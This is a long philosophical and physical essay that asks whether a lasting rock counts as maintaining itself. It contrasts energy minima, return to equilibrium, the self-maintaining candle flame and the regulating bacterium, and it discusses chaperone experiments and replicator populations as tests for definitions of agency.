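# Rocks, energy minima and self-maintenance: does a thing that merely lasts preserve itself, and what follows for defining agency?

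## What is puzzling about a rock that lasts?

A rock is an awkward case for theories that tie agency to self-preservation. Agency is the capacity to act, as opposed to merely undergoing events, and people in several fields have tried to define it without mentioning brains, beliefs or intentions. One approach defines an agent as a system that acts to keep itself the way it is. Cells and dogs fit this definition well enough. A cell rebuilds its membrane, a dog looks for water, and each stays roughly as it was because of what it does. But a rock also stays as it was, and for much longer than a cell or a dog.

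In *The Function of Reason*, the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead (1929) said that a rock lasts eight hundred million years, a tree about a thousand, a man or an elephant fifty or a hundred, a dog twelve and an insect one. "The art of persistence is to be dead," he wrote. He was arguing that the ability to survive can't explain why complex organisms evolved, because rocks already survived far better. The comparison also raises a problem for defining agency. If being an agent meant only keeping oneself the same, a lump of granite would be a better agent than any animal.

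### The argument and four ways out of it

A system's configuration is the arrangement of its parts that has to stay the same for it to count as the same thing. With that word in hand, the problem fits into three statements:

1. An agent is a system that acts to preserve its own configuration.
2. A rock preserves its configuration.
3. A rock is not an agent.

Each claim is plausible alone, but together they conflict if (1) is a complete definition, so that anything that fits it is an agent, and if the rock "preserves" its configuration in the sense the definition requires.

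An obvious reply, and probably a correct one, is that the rock doesn't *act*. But defining agency in terms of acting is circular unless acting can be explained without relying on agency. The reply becomes useful once someone can describe how a cell's way of staying the same differs from a rock's without assuming that only one of them is an agent.

The word "configuration" is also imprecise. A beach rock loses grains whenever the water knocks it against its neighbours, so it keeps its configuration only within some tolerance, and a dog replaces much of its matter while remaining the same dog. We therefore have to decide which changes count as changes in configuration, usually those in shape and mineral structure for the rock and in bodily organisation for the dog.

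One response is to deny that the rock preserves itself. Mark Bickhard's *Interactive Knowing*, a philosophical paper on how norms and meaning could arise in a physical world, holds that some stable things need maintenance and others, such as atoms, do not. If a rock is like an atom in this respect, it has no maintenance to do, and "preserves" is the wrong verb. The definition then needs no rewording, but its defenders must explain what preserving is.

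Another response is to grant that the rock preserves itself and add a condition to the definition. In *Between pebbles and organisms*, van Es and Kirchhoff (2021) add one to the free energy principle, a mathematical theory of self-organisation whose formalism applies to pebbles as readily as to organisms. They require autonomy, meaning that the processes that make up the system must keep one another going, and each must be liable to stop without that support. They want to separate the living from the non-living, but anyone defining agency could do the same. Self-preservation would then still be necessary for agency but no longer sufficient.

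One could instead treat the rock as a limiting case of an agent, much as a physicist treats rest as motion at zero speed. An unreviewed preprint, *Pattern, Persist! Algorithmic Information Conservation and the Thermodynamics of Agency* (2026), offers a scale that could support this view. The scale is the energy that regulation requires in large-scale systems, which falls to zero for something that lasts at equilibrium, such as an isolated atom. The preprint reserves the word "agent" for patterns that contain their own regulator, so it does not adopt this view. Anyone who does adopt it gives up a sharp line between agents and everything else, and has to say where along the scale agency begins to matter.

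The last possibility is to drop self-preservation from the definition of agency. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) start from a definition of agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. They find this definition across biology, philosophy and the study of complex systems. But they point out that one can also describe a rock as having a goal, such as rolling down a hill or even convincing all observers that it is a rock. A definition based on goals therefore needs its own way to exclude rocks.

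### Why people want one definition for cells, animals and machines

All these definitions are functional, meaning that they define agency by what a system does, whatever it is made of. "Clock" works the same way, since a sundial and a quartz watch are both clocks because they tell the time. Anyone who accepts a functional definition and wants to exclude the rock must therefore point to something the rock fails to do, and can't just say that it is made of stone or isn't alive.

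Part of the motive is to find a place for action in the physical world. In a short essay for the website Edge, the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman observed that physics contains happenings but no doings. Yet people readily say that a bacterium, which is just a physical system, swims up a glucose gradient *to get food*. Kauffman asked what such a system must be in order to act on its own behalf. He answered, with some doubt, that it must be able to replicate and to perform a thermodynamic work cycle, a repeating sequence of steps, like an engine's, that turns a flow of energy into work. A rock fails both conditions, but a mule also seems to fail the replication condition. Conditions added to a definition often exclude unintended cases in this way.

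The other motive is that the word "agent" has spread. *Pattern, Persist!* opens by observing that it now covers both a language model that uses tools and a cell that moves in response to chemicals, though the fields concerned share no definition. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016), a work on the origins of cellular life, counts small learning robots, Google's self-driving cars and the Curiosity rover on Mars as autonomous agents. It also points out that these machines resemble the rock more than the cell in one respect. A cell continually replaces its decaying components, while a robot is assembled from parts that persist whether or not it does its job. So anyone who wants a definition that includes the rover has to be careful about requiring an agent to rebuild itself.

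*A Matter of Time* (2026), which proposes a general theory of agency, finds no consensus on when a merely self-organising or goal-directed system becomes an agent. It warns against treating agency as a special possession of living things without explaining how it could emerge by degrees from simpler matter. It argues that anyone who calls a system an agent should specify how the system is organised, the conditions under which it stays viable, and the interventions that others could use to test the claim. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell, whom Quanta Magazine interviewed for *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), is wary of rigid definitions. He understands agency as an entity's capacity to act in the world for reasons of its own, and thinks that all living organisms can act as causes in their own right. His account excludes the rock, but explaining what it means for a bacterium to have reasons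 is nearly as hard as explaining its agency.

Abel and colleagues doubt that the facts about a system can settle on their own whether it is an agent. They use four conditions adapted from earlier philosophical work: an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and adapts its behaviour in light of them. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a prior choice by the observer, such as where to draw the boundary of a person holding a stick, or which variables to include in the causal model. A thermostat stuck at 20 degrees could count as having the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees, and some further principle is needed to dismiss that goal as meaningless. Abel and colleagues call these choices together a reference frame, and in their view a system is or isn't an agent only relative to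 one. They acknowledge that their argument is philosophical, and they leave open which frames are defensible. Their argument raises the possibility that people who disagree about the rock agree on the facts but have chosen different frames.

### A rock, a ball, a flame and a bacterium

Much of the disagreement comes from the phrase "it keeps itself the same", which is true of very different things in different senses. Four examples distinguish these senses.

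The rock on the beach *persists*, meaning that it stays in the same configuration, for whatever reason. It does so because its atoms sit at or near an energy minimum, a configuration from which every small change requires energy. (At a fixed temperature the relevant quantity is free energy, which is energy minus temperature times entropy.) The minimum need not be the lowest one available. Diamond at room temperature is in a metastable state. Graphite has lower free energy, but an energy barrier keeps the diamond from turning into it. A system is in thermodynamic equilibrium when no net flow of energy or matter runs through it, and in that state it can last without any supply. A real rock is close to equilibrium, though it takes in heat by day and gives it off again. Van Es and Kirchhoff quote the neuroscientists Karl Friston and Klaas Stephan, who described a stone as "an open system that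 is largely at equilibrium".

If you push a ball some way up the side of a valley, it rolls back to the bottom. Here the system is the ball together with the valley, and the configuration in question is the ball at the lowest point. The push is a perturbation, a change imposed from outside to see how the system responds. A system *returns* when it goes back to a configuration after a perturbation, for whatever reason. The valley is the ball's basin of attraction, the set of starting configurations from which it ends up in the same place. *The ground of optimization*, an essay on systems that evolve towards a target, uses the same example to show that basins have edges, since a ball placed outside the valley will roll somewhere else or not roll at all. The ball also needs friction, or it would swing from side to side for ever. Friction turns its energy of motion into heat. This loss of usable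 energy is called dissipation, and physicists measure it by the rate at which entropy is produced. It stops when the ball comes to rest.

A rock recovers its shape only after small disturbances. If you press on it lightly, the mineral lattice springs back, but a corner that is knocked off does not grow back.

A candle flame dissipates energy for as long as it exists. Bickhard lists the ways the burning helps to sustain itself. It keeps the temperature above the threshold for combustion. It melts wax, which rises through the wick, and vaporises it there so that it can burn. The hot gas sets up a convection current, which draws in fresh oxygen and carries off waste products. A flame in still air is therefore close to a non-equilibrium steady state, because its overall form stays constant while energy and matter flow through it. It is steady only over a limited time, since the candle gets shorter.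 If the flame is cut off from its surroundings, it goes to equilibrium and goes out.

Bickhard calls the flame "self-maintenant". In the strict sense, *self-maintenance* is persistence that depends on the system's own energy-consuming activity. Whether the word can also apply to things like the rock is disputed.

An energy flow alone does not amount to self-maintenance. *Dissipative Structures, Organisms and Evolution* (Kondepudi, De Bari and Dixon, 2020) describes a class of ordered structures that exist only because processes that dissipate free energy generate and maintain them. Water heated in a pan can form one such structure, a regular pattern of circulating cells. But the stove keeps the water away from equilibrium, as Bickhard remarks in *Process Metaphysics* (2024). A flame, unlike the pan of water, supplies some of the conditions for its own continuation.

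The flame can only burn, even when the wax runs low. A bacterium swimming towards food has an alternative. It keeps swimming while heading up a sugar gradient, but when heading down, it tumbles and swims off in a new direction. The switch matters because swimming feeds the cell on one course and takes it away from food on another. Bickhard points out that the cell needs a way to detect the difference, more than one thing it can do, and a way to switch between them accordingly. The bacterium *regulates*, meaning that it changes its own activity or surroundings in response to conditions, so that a configuration or a variable stays within limits. It also maintains itself in the strict sense, since it would die without its metabolism.

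| Example | Property it illustrates | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Rock on a beach | Persistence | Its configuration today is the same as it was a thousand years ago |
| Ball in a valley | Return | If something pushed it up the slope, it would roll back |
| Candle flame | Self-maintenance (strict sense) | If the burning no longer supplied heat, vapour and draught, the flame would cease |
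| Bacterium swimming towards food | Regulation | If the sugar lay in another direction, the cell would behave differently |

An observer can establish that a thing persists by waiting and comparing it with itself at two times. The other three properties concern what would happen if something were different, so watching an undisturbed rock or ball cannot reveal them. Having one of these properties does not guarantee having the next. The ball returns to the bottom of its valley without maintaining anything, and the flame maintains itself without regulating. A working thermostat regulates the temperature of a room but does nothing to maintain its own casing, which persists in the same way as the rock. How long a thing lasts is also a poor guide to whether it maintains itself, since the flame does so but is gone in hours, while the rock, on the strict definition, does not maintain itself at all.

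The reflexive verb in "the rock keeps itself the same" obscures these differences because it suggests that the rock does something, when the facts about persistence show only that it has not changed. The argument's conclusion depends on which of the four properties replaces the phrase. If preserving one's configuration means persisting, the rock qualifies, along with almost every solid object. If it means returning after a push, the ball qualifies, but the rock does so only when the push is very gentle. Strict self-maintenance excludes both and includes the candle flame, which few people would call an agent. Regulation excludes the flame but includes the thermostat, unless the definition also requires the system to regulate its own configuration.

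## How does a rock's lasting differ physically from a flame's?

The atoms in a rock vibrate about their places roughly ten trillion times a second, and one can break away if it picks up enough energy from its neighbours. A rock lasts because this almost never happens at ordinary outdoor temperatures, whereas a flame lasts because burning keeps replacing the heat and vapour it loses. This contrast is hard to turn into a physical criterion because some things look steady while energy flows through them, and sometimes that energy does nothing to keep them as they are.

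### Minima and barriers

One can picture the possible configurations of a solid as a landscape in which height stands for free energy. A metastable solid sits in a hollow that is not the deepest, and the energy barrier is the height of the ridge it would have to cross, measured from the bottom of its own hollow. Heat supplies random kicks, and the standard estimate of how often one of them carries the system over the ridge is

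rate = attempt frequency × exp(−barrier / *kT*)

Here *T* is the absolute temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. The attempt frequency is about the number of vibrations per second, 10¹³ in a typical solid, and the exponential is the fraction of attempts with enough energy to succeed.

At 300 kelvin (27 °C), *kT* is about 0.026 electronvolts (eV), a unit suited to the energies of chemical bonds. A barrier of 1 eV is 38.7 times *kT*, so about one attempt in 6 × 10¹⁶ succeeds, and the average wait is about 6,300 seconds, or just under two hours. Doubling the barrier squares the odds against success, which raises the average wait to about 10¹³ years, hundreds of times the age of the universe.

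| Barrier | Average wait at 300 K | Average wait at 600 K |
|---|---|---|
| 1 eV | 1.7 hours | 25 microseconds |
| 1.5 eV | 50,000 years | 0.4 seconds |
| 2 eV | 13 trillion years | 1.7 hours |

This calculation includes no energy supply, because a solid behind a 2 eV barrier needs no fuel during its 13 trillion years.

Diamond has only about 0.03 eV per atom more free energy than graphite at room temperature, but it lasts mainly because its carbon atoms would have to break strong bonds before they could rearrange. Well above 1,000 °C, and away from oxygen, diamond turns into graphite. This change takes many steps, so describing it with a single energy barrier is a simplification. Many ordinary rocks are metastable too. Obsidian, a volcanic glass, would have lower free energy as crystals and crystallises over millions of years. Feldspar, the main mineral in granite, forms at high temperatures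 underground and gradually turns to clay where it meets rainwater. Energy minima can therefore explain why rocks last only if local minima count.

These slow changes follow a general principle of thermodynamics that philosophers of physics call the "minus first law" (Te Vrugt, 2021, *The Mereology of Thermodynamic Equilibrium*). Every isolated system has a single equilibrium state, given constraints such as a fixed volume, and enters that state spontaneously, as hot coffee cools to the temperature of the room. The law doesn't specify how long this takes. So if something stays away from equilibrium, either a barrier is delaying its change toward equilibrium or some process keeps reversing that change.

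### Steadiness and dissipation

A system that runs on a constant supply of energy can look the same at every moment, so looking for change will not always reveal it. *Broken detailed balance and non-equilibrium dynamics in living systems* (Gnesotto, Mura and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two conditions for a system that hops at random among several states. The system is in a steady state if the total rate of hops into each state equals the total rate out. It satisfies detailed balance if every transition is as frequent as its reverse. A system can be in a steady state without satisfying detailed balance, which thermodynamic equilibrium requires.

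The same quantities give the rate of entropy production, which measures dissipation. Each pair of states contributes the net traffic between them multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of forward to reverse traffic. The rate is the sum over all pairs, in units of *k*. It is zero when detailed balance holds and positive otherwise.

In a simple example, a system has three states in a ring and hops to each neighbouring state at a rate of 1 per unit of time. By symmetry, it spends a third of its time in each state. It therefore crosses each link at a rate of one third in each direction, so the net flow and the entropy production are both zero.

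If a chemical fuel raises the clockwise rate to 2 and leaves the anticlockwise rate at 1, the system still spends a third of its time in each state, because the ring is still symmetrical. But clockwise traffic on each link is now two thirds and anticlockwise traffic is one third. The net traffic on each link is one third, and the logarithm of the ratio of clockwise to anticlockwise traffic is ln 2, so the three links together produce entropy at a rate of *k* ln 2, or about 0.69 *k*, per unit of time.

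A record of only how much time the system spent in each state would be the same for both rings. Constant occupancies therefore don't show whether a system is dissipating energy. Nor does dissipation show that fuel is maintaining the occupancies, since the second ring dissipates steadily but would have the same occupancies without fuel. The fuel gives the system a direction of travel around the ring. Gnesotto and colleagues discuss a molecular motor that steps forwards and backwards at different rates, which is in effect the second ring unrolled, and they describe a lower limit on its dissipation for a given regularity of movement. Close to that limit, a motor can move more regularly only by dissipating more. Regular movement may be useful to a cell, but it is different from keeping a configuration.

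Biologists have detected such hidden circulation in cells. Gnesotto and colleagues recount an earlier method that required intervention. Experimenters attached a flexible glass fibre to a hair bundle, a sensory structure in a frog's ear, and compared the bundle's spontaneous jitter with its response to periodic pushes. At equilibrium, the two have a fixed relation. The bundle jittered far more than that relation allows, so an internal source of energy had to be moving it.

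Battle, Broedersz and colleagues (2016), in *Broken detailed balance at mesoscopic scales in active biological systems*, found a way to avoid the intervention. They filmed an isolated flagellum, the whip-like appendage that the single-celled alga *Chlamydomonas* uses to swim. They described its shape in each frame with three numbers, the amplitudes of its simplest bending patterns, so that each frame became a point in a three-dimensional space. They then divided the space into boxes and counted how often the moving point crossed each boundary in each direction. The counts showed a net circulation, which is impossible at equilibrium.

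A beating flagellum is plainly active, so this was mainly a check on the method. The harder case was the primary cilium, a hair-like sensor on the surface of many animal cells. On dog kidney cells, its angle and curvature appear to fluctuate at random, as they would if only heat moved it. The same counting procedure showed significant circulation there too. Short recordings produce some apparent circulation by chance, even at equilibrium, so the method estimates that error by resampling segments of the recording. Other researchers have since applied the approach to a protein-based circadian clock and to patterns of cell movement.

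These experiments establish that the flagellum and the cilium are away from equilibrium, but they don't show that either would lose its structure if the circulation stopped. The driven ring, for example, would keep its structure without circulation.

### A pump and the cut-off test

A second model illustrates upkeep. It has two states that differ in energy by 3 *kT*, and the system falls from the upper to the lower at a rate of 1. At equilibrium, thermal fluctuations lift it back at a rate of exp(−3), about 0.05, so it spends exp(−3)/(1 + exp(−3)) of its time in the upper state, or 4.7%.

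Adding a pump that moves the system only upwards, at a rate of 8.95, raises the total upward rate to 9. The downward rate is still 1, so the system spends a constant 90% of its time in the upper state as long as the pump runs. If the pump stops, the occupancy of the upper state falls back towards 4.7% at a rate of 1.05, the sum of the two thermal rates. It reaches about 35% after one unit of time and about 8% after three.

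Maintaining the upper state produces entropy. With the pump on, thermal transitions down from the upper state occur 0.9 times per unit of time, and thermal transitions up to it only 0.005 times. The entropy formula gives about 4.7 *k* per unit of time for these transitions alone. A real pump would add to this total. It would also occasionally run backwards, because a strictly one-way transition would produce infinite entropy.

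An observer who recorded only the system's state would miss all of this. Moves up and down are equally frequent, 0.9 of each per unit of time, so the record looks like that of a system at equilibrium whose "upper" state is the more stable one. Gnesotto and colleagues warn more generally that finding detailed balance in the tracked variables does not prove equilibrium. Here the untracked variable is the route, since the system goes up mostly by the pump and comes down by thermal motion.

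Looking for circulation therefore picks out the driven ring, which doesn't need the energy to preserve its configuration, and misses the pumped pair, which depends on it entirely. A test that sorts them correctly is to stop the energy supply, change nothing else, and see whether the configuration survives. The ring's occupancies stay at one third, but the pumped pair loses its 90% occupancy. Similarly, a rock keeps its shape in permanent darkness, while a flame goes out without oxygen.

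In this cut-off test, the experimenter has to wait long enough after stopping the supply, because a barrier can hold a configuration in place for a while without it. This problem is acute with dormant organisms. The experimenter also needs a control, in case stopping the supply itself does damage. Reducing the supply without stopping it may affect speed before anything else. Gnesotto and colleagues describe starving *E. coli* whose chemical sensing readjusted more and more slowly after each stimulus but remained equally accurate. A positive result shows only that the configuration depends on the supply, not whether the system's own activity turns that supply into upkeep, as strict self-maintenance requires, or whether something else does, like the pump in the model.

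### A protein that lasts in both ways

Biochemists have carried out the cut-off test on individual kinds of protein. A protein is a chain of amino acids that usually works only when folded into a particular shape, its native state. *Non-Equilibrium Protein Folding and Activation by ATP-Driven Chaperones* describes the common view, which goes back to the biochemist Christian Anfinsen, that the native state has the lowest free energy and that the chain will reach it unaided, given enough time. A folded protein would then last for the same reason as a crystal. But cells also contain chaperones, proteins that help other proteins fold, and many of these consume ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel. The ATP might only speed up folding, or it might also hold a protein in its native state when that state is no longer the stable one.

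Goloubinoff, Sassi and colleagues (2018), in *Chaperones convert the energy from ATP into the nonequilibrium stabilization*, tested the second possibility with malate dehydrogenase, an enzyme from pig mitochondria. The enzyme is stable at 25 °C, but at 37 °C in a test tube it lost activity at about 0.007 per minute, or half in roughly 100 minutes. Without ATP, a bacterial chaperone, the ring-shaped GroEL with its lid GroES, did not change this rate. With a steady supply of ATP, the chaperone first revived some enzyme that had been inactive from the start, and activity then held steady even at 37 °C.

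They then cut off the ATP by adding apyrase, an enzyme that breaks it down, and the activity began to fall even though the chaperones were still present. Apyrase had no effect at 25 °C, which rules out that it harms the protein directly. The same protein therefore lasted like a crystal at 25 °C and like the pumped pair at 37 °C, so the difference between the two ways of lasting can't be a difference between kinds of material.

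Goloubinoff and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the amount of available energy. A cell can extract less energy from ATP as its breakdown products, ADP and phosphate, build up. The more ADP the researchers added to the same starting amount of ATP, the less enzyme the chaperones restored.

The chaperones did more than shelter the enzyme inside their rings. In an eight-hour experiment without ATP, 85% of the enzyme was inactive by the end. With ATP, 56 billionths of a mole of rings per litre kept 923 billionths of a mole of enzyme active, so each ring must have rescued at least 17 molecules, far more than it could hold at once. Many of those molecules would have unfolded again and needed another rescue. In the model that Goloubinoff and colleagues fitted to the data, each ring went through several hundred cycles of binding and release.

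In the same model, the native forms are slightly less stable than the non-native ones at 37 °C. With ATP supplying 7.7 kilocalories per mole, they behave as though they were more stable by about 1.8 kilocalories per mole, which means about nineteen native molecules for every non-native one. The chaperones thus convert about 2 kilocalories per mole of ATP's energy into extra stability, and the rest does not add to it.

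Later theoretical work connects these results with the pumped pair. *Theoretical Perspectives on Biological Machines* (2019) derives the share of native protein when either chaperone or ATP is missing, and the result is the ordinary two-state equilibrium formula that gave 4.7% above. *Thermodynamic Space of Chemical Reaction Networks* (2024) reanalyses the malate dehydrogenase data. The ratio of native to misfolded protein was far above its equilibrium value, but the ratios of the active enzyme to its native single units and to partly folded intermediates stayed at equilibrium. In effect, ATP raised the free energy of the misfolded form alone, by an amount that the energy budget limits.

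In a newer experiment, reported in *A fluorescent multi-domain protein reveals the unfolding mechanism of Hsp70*, Tiwari, Fauvet and colleagues (2022) repeatedly switched the ATP supply on and off. They used a different chaperone system, Hsp70, and a version of luciferase, the light-producing enzyme of fireflies. At 38 °C, more than 95% of the luciferase became inactive within 35 minutes. They then added Hsp70 and ATP without lowering the temperature. With a small dose of ATP (0.4 millimoles per litre), less than 40% of the luciferase recovered, and it soon became inactive again as the ATP ran out. With sixteen times as much ATP, nearly 60% recovered and stayed active for more than an hour.

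In another run, which included an additional chaperone, Tiwari and colleagues added the ATP in three doses. The first raised luciferase activity to 35% and the second raised it to 27%, with activity dropping after each. The effect of the third, larger dose lasted longer. This repeated rise and fall is strong evidence that the ATP was responsible, since a slow drift or accidental damage would not follow the doses. Before the first dose, the chaperones were present in excess but had failed to stop the luciferase from clumping, so binding alone was not enough to prevent it.

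A chaperone that consumes ATP can also stabilise a protein partly by equilibrium means. In *Thermodynamic stabilization of substrate protein within the GroEL:ES chaperonin cage*, Xue, Bracher and colleagues (2026) locked the GroEL cage shut with a weakened protein inside, so that the cage could not go through its cycle. The protein's melting temperature rose from 44.3 to 52.4 °C, a stabilisation of 4.6 kilocalories per mole. While the cage is locked, this protection uses no fuel and works in the same way as a deeper hollow in the energy landscape. The earlier result still stands, because a locked cage can't protect seventeen molecules in turn, but the presence of an energy-consuming machine is not enough to establish that the protection depends on consuming energy.

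The cycling also uses a lot of energy. According to *Iterative Annealing Mechanism for Protein and RNA Chaperones* (2025), GroEL uses 60 to 120 ATP molecules to fold a single molecule of Rubisco, the enzyme with which plants fix carbon. Like the two-state system with its external pump, the malate dehydrogenase does none of this work itself, but a cell that makes its own chaperones and ATP does.

### Convection, flames and populations

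In the chaperone experiments, the supply preserves a shape that the protein could also have at equilibrium under milder conditions. By contrast, the dissipative structures that Kondepudi and colleagues describe have no equilibrium version. One example is the circulating cells in a heated pan of water, which do not occur at equilibrium at any temperature.

*Dissipation + Utilization = Self-Organization* (Crecraft, 2023) reviews how dissipative structures arise, a question central to the work of the physical chemist Ilya Prigogine. Close to equilibrium, flows are proportional to the forces that drive them, and a given set of conditions allows only one steady state. A thin layer of water over gentle heat, for example, conducts the heat upwards without circulating. With stronger heating, the proportionality breaks down, other steady states become possible, and old ones may become unstable. Once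 the heating is strong enough, any slight disturbance in the water grows instead of dying away, and the layer circulates until the heat is turned off.

A driven system of this kind can have a basin of attraction, just as a ball in a valley does. A candle flame bends in a light draught and then straightens, but a hard puff puts it out. The unlit candle is also stable. Wax and air together have much more free energy than the carbon dioxide and water they would turn into, but an energy barrier keeps them from reacting at room temperature. Like a diamond, the cold candle stays as it is until something, such as a match, supplies the energy to cross the barrier. The same candle in the same air can therefore last in two states, and only the lit one uses fuel. The barrier also explains why a flame does not come back if oxygen is restored after the wick has cooled, whereas luciferase recovered with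 each new dose of ATP.

Unlike a rock, a flame does not sit in a local minimum of free energy. At constant temperature and pressure, free energy ranks the possible states of an undriven system, and the lowest is the most stable. Physicists have looked for a similar quantity that would rank driven states. One candidate is the rate of entropy production, the idea being that a system settles into the state with the highest rate, as when convection replaces conduction or a spark turns a slow reaction into a fire. But Crecraft reports that this principle remains controversial, and Prigogine and his colleague Paul Glansdorff concluded that no general ranking of this type can exist. Physicists can often explain why a particular flame or convection cell is stable, but only by examining its own flows and reactions.

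A further way of lasting applies to populations. The chemist Addy Pross gave it the name dynamic kinetic stability, and he and Robert Pascal, among others, have used it to think about the origin of life. Imagine molecules that make copies of themselves from some resource and also fall apart. If *X* is the number of copies and *R* the amount of resource, then

rate of change of *X* = *cRX* − *dX*

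where *c* measures how readily a molecule copies itself and *d* how quickly it decays. The population holds steady when *cR* equals *d*, so that each molecule leaves on average one copy before it breaks down. Suppose the average molecule lasts a day. After ten days only about one in 22,000 of the original molecules remains, yet the population is as large as ever. Each individual is short-lived, and the kind persists because copying keeps pace with decay.

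The configuration that lasts here is therefore a pattern shared by many molecules, and the lifetime of any one molecule doesn't measure how long the pattern lasts. If the resource runs out, the copying term disappears and the population shrinks at the rate *d*, so it fails the cut-off test much as a flame does.

Self-copying molecules can keep their numbers away from equilibrium only if copying is nearly irreversible. A catalyst speeds up a reaction in both directions, and a self-copying molecule catalyzes its own production. Near equilibrium, it would therefore speed up its own destruction as well, and its numbers would settle at their equilibrium value, with no advantage from copying. The population can stay away from that value only while each round of copying dissipates free energy.

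Competition gives this stability another feature that diamonds lack. Suppose two kinds of replicator live on one resource that arrives at a constant rate. Each kind can hold steady only at its own level of resource, *d*/*c*. The kind with the lower level keeps multiplying until it has drawn the resource down that far. The other then decays faster than it can copy itself and dies out, even if the difference between their levels is tiny. Two crystals on a shelf have no such effect on each other. One can rank minima by free energy, but one cannot always rank replicators on a single scale, because kind A may outlast B and B may outlast C, while C produces something that poisons A.

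## Can a thing at equilibrium be said to maintain itself?

People say that a granite kerb has maintained its shape for a century, without meaning that it used fuel to do so. In the strict sense, a system maintains itself only if its persistence depends on its own energy-consuming activity, so the granite doesn't count. But the strict sense isn't obviously the right one, and there is a serious case that the granite does maintain itself.

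### The case for the granite

When something slightly displaces an atom in granite, the bonds around the atom act like springs and pull it back. If their stiffness is 100 newtons per metre, a plausible figure for a chemical bond, moving the atom by a hundredth of a nanometre stores about 0.03 eV. Heat constantly moves the atoms by roughly this much, and the forces that return them come from the rock's own atoms. One could reasonably say that the parts of the rock keep one another in place.

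Baruch Spinoza went much further. In Part III of his *Ethics* (1677), he wrote that everything, so far as it is in itself, "endeavours to persist in its own being" (proposition 6), and he identified this endeavour with the thing's actual essence (proposition 7). He made no exception for stones. In a letter of 1674, he imagined a moving stone that becomes conscious of its effort to keep moving, and said it would believe itself free.

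Spinoza's proof starts from the claim that only an external cause can destroy a thing. He inferred that each thing opposes whatever could destroy it and so strives to go on existing. The inference is doubtful. If granite contains nothing that would destroy it, it will last if left alone, but it doesn't follow that it will resist a hammer. Among commentators, Jonathan Bennett thought the proof failed at about this point, while Don Garrett has defended it. The stone in Spinoza's letter keeps moving by inertia, which requires no effort in the ordinary sense. If inertia counts as striving, Spinoza's doctrine covers the rock, but then striving to persist may amount to no more than persisting.

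W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), reached a similar position through mathematics. He counted behaviour as adaptive if it keeps essential variables, such as body temperature, within the limits an organism can survive. An adapted organism is then a stable system, one whose state stays within a region or returns to it. Ashby used "equilibrium" for any state that a system's own rule of change leaves unchanged. This is broader than thermodynamic equilibrium and covers a steady flame as well as a rock.

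Ashby's *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962) gives an example that uses only numbers. A computer starts with its memory full of digits from 0 to 9. It repeatedly picks two of them, multiplies them, and replaces the first with the last digit of the product. An odd number times an even one is even, so the even digits gradually displace the odd ones. Zero times anything is zero, so the zeros then displace the other even digits. Ashby described this in the language of natural selection, and he meant the comparison seriously. He wrote, "Every machine, as it goes to equilibrium, performs the corresponding act of selection" (quoted on the Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work on cybernetics).

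The zeros survive because of the rules of multiplication, not because of anything they do. If they still count as adapted to their world, then a pebble counts as adapted to its beach. Ashby's approach has the advantage of showing that one mathematical theory of stability can cover both pebbles and people, but it doesn't show that they achieve stability in the same way.

### The case against

Maintaining a roof means doing work, such as replacing slates, without which it would begin to leak. If a roof needs no work for fifty years, it has lasted that long without anyone maintaining it. Likewise, a system maintains itself only if it does something without which it would lose its configuration.

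The bonds in granite are part of the configuration whose persistence we want to explain, although they seem to meet this condition because the rock would fall apart without them. They can't disappear while everything else about the granite stays the same, because being granite is largely a matter of having atoms bonded in that way. A flame, by contrast, can stop producing heat while the wick, wax and air remain as they were, and it then goes out.

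The energy for recovery also comes from different places. Displacing the atom takes 0.03 eV of work, and the bonds release only that amount when it returns, so the disturbance supplies the energy for the recovery. When a draught bends a candle flame, energy from the wax straightens it again, and the flame keeps burning wax even when there is no draught.

Bickhard's account of norms and meaning begins from this difference. In *Process Metaphysics* he describes "energy-well" stability, which lasts until something supplies enough energy to disrupt it. An atom can last this way for cosmological periods, though the energy in a star can break it up. An atom remains stable when it is isolated and goes to equilibrium, whereas a flame goes out. Bickhard concludes that far-from-equilibrium stability, like the flame's, requires maintenance and energy-well stability does not.

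Bickhard also argues, in *The Interactivist Model*, that the world consists ultimately of processes and contains no unchanging particles. Change is then the default, and all stability needs an explanation, including that of an atom. But the explanation need not involve upkeep. An atom can be stable because leaving its present state would take more energy than it has available. So the need to explain granite's stability doesn't show that granite maintains itself.

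Unlike the flame, Bickhard's bacterium can switch between activities, tumbling when swimming stops taking it towards sugar. This maintains its ability to maintain itself, and Bickhard calls such a system *recursively self-maintenant*. The switching depends on parts that stay fairly stable while it happens, such as the cell wall. Metabolism renews these parts too, but more slowly. A tumble takes only about a tenth of a second, so the wall can serve as a fixed structure during it, much as a stone wall would.

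Bickhard thinks biological functions, and with them a basic form of success and failure, come from the need for maintenance. On his account, a process serves a function for a far-from-equilibrium system if it helps that system persist. Functions are therefore relative to a system. A parasite's heartbeat, for example, is functional for the parasite but dysfunctional for its host.

The main rival account, associated with the philosopher Ruth Millikan, derives functions from evolutionary history. On this account, kidneys have the function of filtering blood because natural selection favoured ancestral kidneys that filtered it. In objection, Bickhard imagines that the molecules in a room come together by chance to form an exact copy of a lion in a zoo. The copy's kidneys filter blood just as well as the lion's, but on the historical account they have no function because they have no evolutionary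 history. He concludes that functions in the historical sense make no difference to what a system does.

A defender of the granite can still object that if a draught serves a function by helping a flame persist, a chemical bond should serve one by helping a rock persist. Bickhard can reply that the flame depends on continuing activity and the rock doesn't. That difference is real, but the fact that something will stop without support doesn't by itself show that the support can succeed or fail in a normative sense.

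Hans Jonas, a philosopher of biology, drew a similar contrast in terms of identity. A stone remains the same stone because its matter stays together, whereas an organism continually exchanges its matter, so its identity has to lie in a form that metabolism renews. In his essay "Biological Foundations of Individuality" (1968), Jonas reserved individuality for entities "whose being is their own doing". He used the term "needful freedom" for the way an organism doesn't depend on any particular atoms but can never stop taking in new ones. Exchanging matter can't be the whole difference between organisms and other things, since a candle flame replaces its gases much faster than a dog replaces its tissues.

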